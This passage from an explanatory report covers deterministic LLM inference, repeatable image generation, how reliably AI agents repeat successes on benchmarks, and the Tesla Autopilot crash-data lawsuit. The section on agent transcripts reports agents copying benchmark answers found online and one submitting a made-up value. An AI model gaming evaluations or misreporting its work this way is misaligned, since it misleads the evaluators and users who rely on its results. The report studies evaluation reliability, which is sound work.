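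The lab then rewrote the three kinds of operation in which the model adds up long rows of numbers, so that the order of addition stayed the same at every batch size. Engineers call such operations batch-invariant. After this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size had caused the variation.

The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. The lab had not tried hard to speed it up.

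Queens is in New York City, so the first split was harmless. The experiment also covers only one prompt and one model, and a one-word answer has far fewer chances for a near-tie than a 1,000-token biography. But Joshi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's accuracy on the same test questions, at temperature zero, varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

### Remedies and what they cost

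Other developers soon adopted the lab's method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published the same month, describes how the team built it into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM, SGLang's main open-source rival, also has a batch-invariant mode.

A fixed order of addition is slow because it cannot suit every batch size. An order that keeps all the cores busy for one request creates needless steps for forty. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode, depending on the workload. Zhao and colleagues, using larger models, measured losses of up to 74%. A single request that needs a repeatable answer can also slow the whole batch. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per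 second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, output fell to 415 tokens per second because all of them had to use the slower calculation.

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the server work at full speed and checks the result afterwards:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens in the normal way, in whatever batch happens to be running.
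2. The same model recalculates those tokens in a single pass that always has the same size, with dummy tokens to fill any gap. Since the size never changes, neither does the order of addition.
3. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's choice at that point, throws away the rest and continues from there.

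The check takes little time because a model can process existing tokens in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. The check also overwrites the intermediate results that the server stores for later steps, since rounding differences in them could affect the next tokens.

In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, only 2% less than the server with no guarantee. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the eighth. The server had to redo at most 11% of the tokens in these tests, but that share depends heavily on how many tokens it checks at a time. In a separate test at 12 requests a second, it redid about 7% of the tokens when checking 32 at a time and 46% when checking 256, because one mismatch discards everything after it. The prototype also briefly pauses every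 request on the server during a check, including those that don't need one.

A third approach keeps the fast calculations and holds the batch size constant. CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt on its own, then fills the batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size while the model writes. Zhao and colleagues report 15% to 324% more output than with batch-invariant calculation. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, presented in November 2026) fixes the dimensions of the calculation only for requests that need protection. Its faster version delivered a little over twice the output of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Each team tested its own system on its own choice of models and hardware, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems. They do show that repeatable answers can be produced with less loss of output than early methods caused.

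Even a "deterministic" setting may not make results exactly repeatable. A server can split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request, and either can change the order of a sum even if the batch size has no effect. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, varied these conditions and checked whether the model's scores stayed the same to the last bit. They tested two configurations of vLLM's deterministic mode and two of SGLang's. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every type, and neither vLLM configuration matched in any of 90 comparisons of prompts split in different ways. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the text, and Qin and colleagues don't necessarily consider it a bug. Still, an auditor who needs exact repetition should test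 the setting on the model in question.

Vosti's developers define a system as deterministic if it produces identical scores and tokens whenever the model, configuration, prompt and random state are the same. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons in their tests, and they support it with computer-checked proofs. It runs more slowly than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

### The same seed, a different picture

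In *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026), Conde, Qi and colleagues showed that image generators have the same problem. They tested six models on three types of GPU with up to 100 prompts per set. For each prompt, they used the same seed to generate an image alone and then in a batch, usually of eight. Exact repeats of each run always matched to the last bit, which rules out random noise as the cause.

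Five of the six models almost always produced a different image in a batch than alone. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, FLUX 3 Klein averaged 0.999 in its standard 16-bit number format, a difference too small to notice. Janus-Pro-7B averaged about 0.4 over 100 prompts, a visibly different picture. Janus-Pro builds an image from a sequence of tokens, as a language model builds a text, so one changed token can alter all the later ones. Conde and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation for its sensitivity but have not confirmed it. The sixth model, HiDream-O1, produced identical images alone and in a batch in a 16-bit format and one 8-bit format, but not in another 8-bit format.

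Most of the altered images were as good as the originals. The exceptions included a scoreboard that Qwen-Image drew correctly when generating it alone, but with wrong or corrupted digits when generating it in a batch. Increasing the batch size from one image to eight changed the results far more than increasing it from eight to 32. When the researchers kept the batch size constant and changed only the other prompts in the batch, the images stayed the same in the cases they tested.

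Generating images one at a time makes them repeatable on a given GPU, but they can still change on another type of GPU. When Conde and colleagues moved Janus-Pro to another type of GPU, all 100 images changed. HiDream-O1's images also changed between GPUs in a separate test, although batching had not affected them in the same number format. The researchers want anyone who publishes a comparison or safety audit of image models to report the batch size, number format and GPU as well as the prompt and seed. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the model or the equipment changed.

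### Repeatable answers and the spread of behaviour

Joshi and colleagues object to the whole effort, arguing that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible outputs, and that a tester who looks at one fixed output per prompt will underestimate rare and dangerous ones. For example, at temperature zero the refund agent looks up the order every time, so a tester would not see it deny a request. If the company then runs it at temperature one, it will deny about one request in 52. Rounding differences would not have exposed the risk either, because they change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, and a token at 1.9% is far behind one at 63.7%.

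This is a good argument against testing safety with a single temperature-zero answer per prompt, but a weak one against deterministic servers, because repeatable arithmetic does not require temperature zero. SGLang and CoRun can both tie the random draws to a seed for each request. A tester can run the refund agent with 1,000 different seeds, count the denials, and then replay any of them exactly to find out what caused it. Without a deterministic server, the tester could still count the denials but might not be able to reproduce a particular one.

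Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They call exact repetition extremely valuable for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for certain audits. As a general goal, they prefer "distributional reproducibility", in which the frequencies of different outcomes stay stable even though individual answers vary. Hydari and Iqbal likewise recommend seeded runs for diagnosing a fault and repeated runs for measuring how an agent behaves in use. Whether servers should be deterministic by default is still disputed, and the answer depends heavily on the cost. Joshi and colleagues add that on a deterministic system, an attack that works once will work every time. This is true, but the engineers fixing the weakness also gain a test case that reproduces it every time.

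### The records needed to repeat one output

To repeat an output exactly, an investigator needs a record of everything that affected the scores or the choice of token.

| Record | What it has to include |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights and their number format, not just the product's name |
| Full prompt | The user's text, hidden instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and descriptions of available tools |
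| Sampling settings | Temperature, and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens |
| Seed | The starting point of the random draws, and how the server assigns draws to requests |
| Software | Versions of the program that runs the model and of the GPU's libraries, and whether a deterministic mode was on |
| Hardware | The type of GPU, how many there were, and how the server divided the model among them |

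On a server without a working deterministic mode, the investigator also needs the batch sizes during the run. These change from token to token, and operators have little reason to store them. Even CoRun guarantees the same output only while the weights, settings, software and hardware stay the same. For an agent, the record must also include what each tool returned. A later section describes how investigators replay incidents from such records.

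A customer who reaches a model over the internet can save the prompt, the settings and the seed, but usually cannot verify the rest. Joshi and colleagues note that a provider may install new weights under the same name without telling anyone. Suppose a company saves a harmful answer in March, the provider updates the model in April, and the company reruns the prompt in May and gets a harmless answer. The company's records are still accurate, but the provider's service no longer performs the calculation they describe. The same seed produces the same random draws, but the software applies them to different probabilities. The company cannot tell whether the update removed the fault or whether the old model would also have answered harmlessly on most attempts.

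OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint with its answers to help customers notice such changes. It promises only "mostly consistent" output when a seed is repeated. Saved token probabilities can also help reveal a change. Rounding might change a token's probability from 50% to 48%, but it is unlikely to change it from 99% to 40%, so a shift that large on an identical prompt points to a change in the model or its settings. These records can help detect a change, but reproducing the March answer requires the old weights, which only the provider can have kept if the model is closed.

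## How reliably AI agents repeat a success

Developers often report how many tasks an AI agent completed when it tried each task once. Anyone who plans to run the agent unattended also needs to know how often it would succeed if it repeated the same task.

### How small differences grow

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model writes text one token at a time. In the outer loop, the surrounding software turns the finished text into an action, such as a database search, and adds the result to the model's next input. If the model searches for "active" records in one run and for "active" or "pending" records in another, the agent gets two different lists, and all later steps in each run build on that run's list.

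Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted, so a three-point improvement measured with one run per task may be luck. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test that uses real business software, the same agent earned from 0 to 19 of 28 points on one task, even though the testers reset the software to the same state before each run.

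Long tasks are difficult because each step is another chance to fail. If a task has N steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the chance of success is p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that with 99% accuracy per step, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. They can notice and correct a mistake, which raises the chance of success, but their mistakes also cluster. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Part of this gap may arise because hard tasks cause many errors, even if one error doesn't lead to another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats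 independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law. It suggests that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

### One success in k attempts, or k successes

Researchers use two measures of repeated success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from tests of code generation, where a programmer can generate several versions and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a customer needs the agent to get it right every time. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

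pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester calculates these values for each task separately and then averages them over the tasks. The order matters because agents with the same average success rate can behave differently. For example, an erratic agent might succeed half the time on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest.

| Agent | Average success | At least one success in eight | All eight succeed |
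|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A company could leave the steady agent unattended once it knew which tasks the agent could do. The erratic agent is more useful to a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures. It would be a poor choice for paying refunds, because the company cannot easily reverse a payment to the wrong person.

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate both measures from n runs with c successes. *τ-bench* gives these formulas for each task, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

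pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 80% would give 51%, but that shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average when there are so few runs.

The earlier calculation for failure-free trials also applies to agents. Five successes in five runs show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent's success rate is above 55%. Twenty successes in twenty runs raise that lower limit to 86%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the sampling error of both estimates, so that testers can report a margin of error with each.

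### Repeated success in late 2026

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt passed only if the company's records ended in the correct state, with no unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. An agent with a 66.5% chance of success on every task would complete only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 was therefore much more consistent than such an agent, with its failures concentrated on particular tasks.

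Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can also differ between runs.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. Experienced engineers wrote 100 programming tasks, and seven models attempted each task five times. The average score includes partial credit, but a task counts as solved only if the agent earns full credit.

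| Model | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in five | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 |

The difference between the top two average scores could be chance. But as Vrdoljak and colleagues point out, a user who can check several attempts would favour Opus 5.5, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra's consistency. They chose the tasks to be difficult for current models, so agents would probably repeat their successes more often on routine work. However, they discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. A user would count an unfinished run as a failure, so the published figures may somewhat overstate the agents' reliability.

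A steady total score can also hide variation on individual tasks. Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more from one round of runs to the next than any other model's, but its total score changed the least because gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power mean more by reliability than repeating a success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in these and other safety-critical industries to define four dimensions of reliability, with twelve metrics.

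| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change, or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
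| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are |

The researchers, all at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. Agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions. In further tests, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

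Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The newest models broke fewer rules, though the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

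The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the researchers measured consistency. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the aim is to measure consistency separately from ability. The least accurate of the 15 agents completes 16.7% of its tasks but has the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes. If the old version of an agent never solved a task and the new version solves it four times out of five, the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although most users would prefer the new version.

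Overall reliability scores, which leave out safety, range from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, so reliability had less room to rise. The evidence that agents often fail to repeat a success is stronger than the comparison of trends because it doesn't depend on this scale and because tests by Li and colleagues and by Vrdoljak and colleagues also support it.

### What transcripts revealed behind the scores

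Many of the same researchers had already worked on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, a public system for testing different agents under the same conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs by 9 models, costing about $40,000, on 9 benchmarks that cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The team saved a transcript of every run. They searched the transcripts from four benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviours that a user describes, and then checked a sample of the results by hand.

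Some agents earned credit without doing the work. *The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL)* (Kirgis, 2025) reports eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, in which an agent found the official answer online. In one, the benchmark's dataset appeared in Claude Sonnet 3.7's search results, and the agent took the answer from it. On a different task, DeepSeek V3 was supposed to reproduce a scientific paper's results, but it failed to process a file and submitted a made-up value.

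Other transcripts showed that a low score can reflect a faulty test. On three benchmarks, agents hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles may not have caused every failure, but they make the scores harder to interpret. The team also found that an official agent program for τ-bench included real test tasks among its worked examples. The team had already paid for runs with that program and had to exclude them.

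Harmless and harmful failures also received the same score. An agent scores zero on a web task whether it gives no answer or publishes a user's credit card number. In flight-booking tasks, the team found agents that paid with the wrong card.

HAL has since grown to 26,597 runs, and the team has paused adding new models to concentrate on reliability, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website. A result from late 2025 shows how much a score can depend on the agent software and the grading as well as the model. The team had tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its own agent software on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the computations in published papers. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, then told the team about much better results with Anthropic's Claude Code software, according to Princeton University's *Insights* page. With Claude Code, the model scored 77.8%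 under automatic grading. The team corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the score to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved.

The Princeton researchers also found leaks in their own reliability study. On the GAIA benchmark, an agent could read the correct answers in a file stored beside its task, learn the benchmark's name from a folder path, or find copies of the answers online. The researchers fixed all three leaks before publishing the final results.

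*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of checking to individual successes. For each recorded pass, it checks whether the benchmark's scorer gives the same verdict again, whether the transcript shows where the answer came from, whether the agent described its work truthfully, and whether five further runs agree with one another. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 76 of 180 did.

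Most of the remaining passes did not involve cheating. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed the stability check, more than failed any other check. Sediqin and colleagues also found that the stability check gives inconsistent results. When they repeated 87 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result varied on 25% of them. In a second round, on 50 of those tasks, it varied on 46%. Five runs per task are evidently too few for a precise estimate.

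### The records needed to repeat an agent test

An outsider who wants to check a published agent test needs more than the model's name and its score.

| Record | What it has to include |
|---|---|
| Task files | The exact instructions and attachments |
| Environment image | A copy of the software, files and databases as they stood at the start of each run |
| Tool results | What websites and other outside services returned during the run |
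| Agent software | The version of the program around the model, its prompts, tools and step limits, and the model version and settings |
| Scorer version | The scoring code and reference answers, with any corrections made by hand |
| Number of runs | All runs, including those the tester discarded or repeated, and the reasons |
| All transcripts | Failures as well as successes, with the files the agent produced |

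An outsider who has the transcripts, the agent's output files and the scorer can look for shortcuts and recalculate the scores without rerunning the agent. Sediqin and colleagues could do this for 97 of the 108 tasks they took from Agents' Last Exam. The scorers for the other 11 did not run offline. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that every test report state how complete the record of each run is. Readers would then know in advance how much they can check.

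Running the agent again also requires the task files, environment image and agent software. Saved tool results help only while the new run makes the same requests as the old one. If the agent opens a web page that nobody saved, the tester has to use the live page, which may have changed. Vrdoljak and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each agent a frozen copy of the code and no internet access. Before any agent starts, they also check that the scorer gives full marks to the engineer's own solution and zero to the unchanged code.

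Publishing all these records can spoil the test, because developers may train future models on the answers. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe how this happened to SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after an audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined and evidence that models had memorised solutions.

There are partial remedies. Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 of their 100 tasks, so outsiders can repeat about a quarter of the test but have to trust the company about the rest. The company must also withhold the transcripts of the 76 private tasks, because they contain the instructions and often a working solution. An independent auditor could check those transcripts confidentially. HAL publishes its transcripts encrypted, with the decryption program on the same website. The encryption stops automated collection but would not stop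 a developer who wanted the answers.

Cost also limits how often an evaluation can be repeated. HAL's runs averaged less than $2 each, but the team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because it expected a single evaluation to cost about $20,000. Five repetitions would have cost about $100,000. Rescoring saved outputs is much cheaper, so an auditor with a small budget could rescore every run and repeat only a random sample of tasks.

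The sample of runs that an auditor repeats has to include failures. Sediqin and colleagues found that when repeated runs of a recorded success disagreed, they scored lower on average than the original run, while repeated runs of recorded failures tended to score higher. The average across all tasks barely changed. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because the recorded successes include some lucky runs and the recorded failures some unlucky ones. An auditor who repeated only the successes would therefore see the score fall even if the developer had reported every run honestly.

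## The data dispute over a fatal Tesla crash

Investigators cannot rerun a fatal car crash as testers can rerun an AI agent, so they depend on the records that survive. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a 2019 death in Florida, the most detailed record reached Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have this record, and the lawyers recovered a copy from the wrecked car more than five years after the crash.

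### The crash and the verdict

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road. He was using Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features that includes cruise control and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Drivers must watch the road while using it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

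McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later settled with the victims' side. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo also sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, because the owner's manual restricts Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. They also argued that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that the car should have warned McGee or braked. Tesla blamed McGee alone. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argues that no existing car would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

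In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million of $129 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits the total to $172 million, but the plaintiffs dispute this (Michigan Public, 2025).

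Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did several business and legal groups. One of these groups, the Washington Legal Foundation, argued that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment, according to its summary, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

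### Where the data went

When a Tesla crashes, its Autopilot computer normally gathers the relevant data into a single file, which the company calls a snapshot. The car sends the file to Tesla, where software unpacks it, distributes the parts across the company's servers and indexes them by one identifier for the car's computer and another for the trip. Engineers can use the data to make an "augmented video" of what the car's systems were detecting and commanding before the crash. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes this procedure and the dispute over the data from a fatal crash.

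In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report from court records that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash, received an automatic confirmation, and then "unlinked" its own copy. Tesla's cars routinely do this after an upload. Unlinking marks a file for deletion, but the contents can stay on the chip until the computer overwrites them. Once the car had unlinked its copy, Tesla held the only one that anyone could open by ordinary means.

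The Florida Highway Patrol asked for the data first. Its investigator, Corporal David Riso, testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and instructed him what to write in a letter instead. He received call logs and the owner's manual but not the snapshot, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which quotes the trial transcript and is strongly hostile to Tesla.

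In June 2019 Riso took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after it found evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. Switching on the computer can start a software update that overwrites deleted files. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, told the jury that switching it on had endangered the snapshot.

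The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It said it had searched for the snapshot under both identifiers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any augmented videos that existed. At a second hearing in May, Tesla said it had already handed over all the log data it had.

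That August the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them since 2019. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical adviser, a hacker known as greentheonly who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas, strongly objected. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed to let him examine the data himself. In October he opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found key data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

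The plaintiffs say that Tesla had indexed the snapshot correctly and that someone later tried to delete it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla calls the episode a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer Joel Smith conceded that the company had been "clumsy", but told the jury that it would never have hidden data that helped its defence.

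In April 2025, before the trial, Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she did not find sufficient evidence that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot, but refused to declare Tesla the loser or to treat the alleged defect in Autopilot as proven. Those penalties require proof of bad faith, a burden she described as exceptionally high, so her ruling is not a finding that Tesla acted in good faith. The October 2025 order sanctioning Tesla for "willful" violations, quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), was issued under Florida's state court rules in a different crash case, over different documents. Electrek's 2026 article mistakenly attributes it to the trial judge in this case.

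### What the recovered data could settle

By June 2025 the two sides agreed on much of what had happened in the last minute or so before the crash. The table combines the agreed facts with two distances from the augmented video that the jury saw. The times for the two detections are approximate and assume a steady speed of 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
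| 66 seconds | A visual alert tells McGee that cruise control will not brake, because he is overriding its speed limit |
| Last 30 seconds | McGee's foot on the accelerator overrides the system's 45 mph limit, and the car reaches 62 mph |
| About 1.9 seconds | The car detects a vehicle 170 feet away |
| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot aborts and displays a visual alert |
| About 1.3 seconds | The car detects a pedestrian 116 feet away |
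| Impact | Neither automatic emergency braking nor the collision warning has activated |

The plaintiffs also said that log data showed the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away. Smith argued that the video proved McGee had plenty of time to react, and McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that the same video showed the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both arguments fit the data, because an attentive driver could have stopped and the car gave no warning of the obstacle.

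The car did not record why Autopilot aborted, and its data did not establish which functions were working. McGee never pressed the accelerator beyond 20% of its travel, a level at which Autopilot stays engaged, but the parties disagreed about whether the pressure had disabled emergency braking. Moore never firmly concluded that the brakes should have activated.

The car may also have detected the Tahoe without being able to respond to it. Tesla says the car detected the Tahoe only through a "shadow mode", software that gathered data for future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. If that is right, the video shows what one program had recognised, but the system that could have stopped the car may not have had that information. The plaintiffs could still ask why Tesla had not connected the two. Tesla says that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused dangerous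 stops for hazards that weren't there.

The warnings also look different depending on the period chosen. Tesla counts one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The court's list of agreed facts includes no alert between the one at 66 seconds and the one that accompanied the abort. Both accounts can be true if the other warnings came in the first nine seconds of Tesla's period. A lawyer can therefore describe the same drive as having repeated warnings or as having almost none for more than a minute.

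The sides also disagreed about whether McGee's hands were on the wheel. Tesla says the car detected them there continuously for the last 20 seconds, while Schreiber told the jury that the snapshot showed them off the wheel. A steering-wheel sensor cannot detect where a driver is looking, and that information came from McGee's own statements.

Older records show that McGee had 23 "strikeouts" in three months of ownership, in which the car locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. These records support the claim that Tesla had evidence of his misuse and did little to restrict it. But they could not show whether he would have reached for the phone in a car without Autopilot, and Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that any answer would be speculative.

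### Two rules for vehicle recorders

Part 563 of the US vehicle regulations sets the minimum data that event data recorders must store from the few seconds around a crash. Manufacturers do not have to install a recorder, but nearly all new cars have one. Under the version in force in 2019, a recorder had to store 15 items. These included speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on, all sampled twice a second for the five seconds before impact. It also had to store the change in speed over up to a quarter of a second during the crash, the driver's seat-belt status and the timing of the front airbags. If an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data against overwriting. In December 2024 the federal road-safety regulator extended the pre-crash record to 20 seconds, with ten samples a second, for future cars.

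UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems. These let the driver stop watching the road until the car prompts them to take over, so after a crash investigators need to know whether the driver or the system was driving. The regulation requires a recorder that logs events instead of continuous measurements. The recorder must log when the system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it, and any emergency manoeuvre, detected collision or severe failure. Each entry includes the date, the time to within a second and, where relevant, the reason.

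The UN rule does not require a fixed number of seconds of recording around a crash, because the recorder logs these events whenever they happen and overwrites the oldest entries when it is full. The rule leaves the availability of the data to national law. According to a note in the regulation, one country specifies 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

The UN rule could not have covered McGee's car because it came into force after the crash, the United States does not apply it, and Autopilot requires the driver's attention at all times. The comparison below supposes that a similar recorder had been in the car.

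| Data at issue | US event data recorder | UN recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes, for 5 seconds (20 under the amendment) | No |
| Accelerator and brake | Yes, for the same period | Only when the driver uses them to override the system |
| Autopilot's status and abort | Not required | Yes, as a change of status or a request to take over |
| Warnings to the driver | Not required | Requests to take over only |
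| Camera video, radar, detected objects and planned path | Not required | No |
| Strikeouts on earlier drives | No | Related requests to take over, until newer entries replace them |

The US recorder would have preserved McGee's speed, his foot on the accelerator and the absence of braking, which were the strongest evidence against him. It did not have to record whether Autopilot was on, but a UN-style recorder would have done so. Of these three records, only Tesla's snapshot contained the detections that both sides argued about at trial.

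### A record in one company's hands

The University of Michigan could check Epic's sepsis alarm because the hospital held the scores and the patients' records. Riso had custody of the Autopilot computer but relied on Tesla to read it. Fortune (2018) had reported this problem after an earlier fatal crash, when federal investigators needed Tesla's cooperation because the car stored its data in a proprietary format. Part 563 avoids this problem for event data recorders by requiring manufacturers to make a reading tool commercially available, and the UN rule requires access through a standard interface. Neither rule requires manufacturers to provide such a tool for a file like the snapshot.

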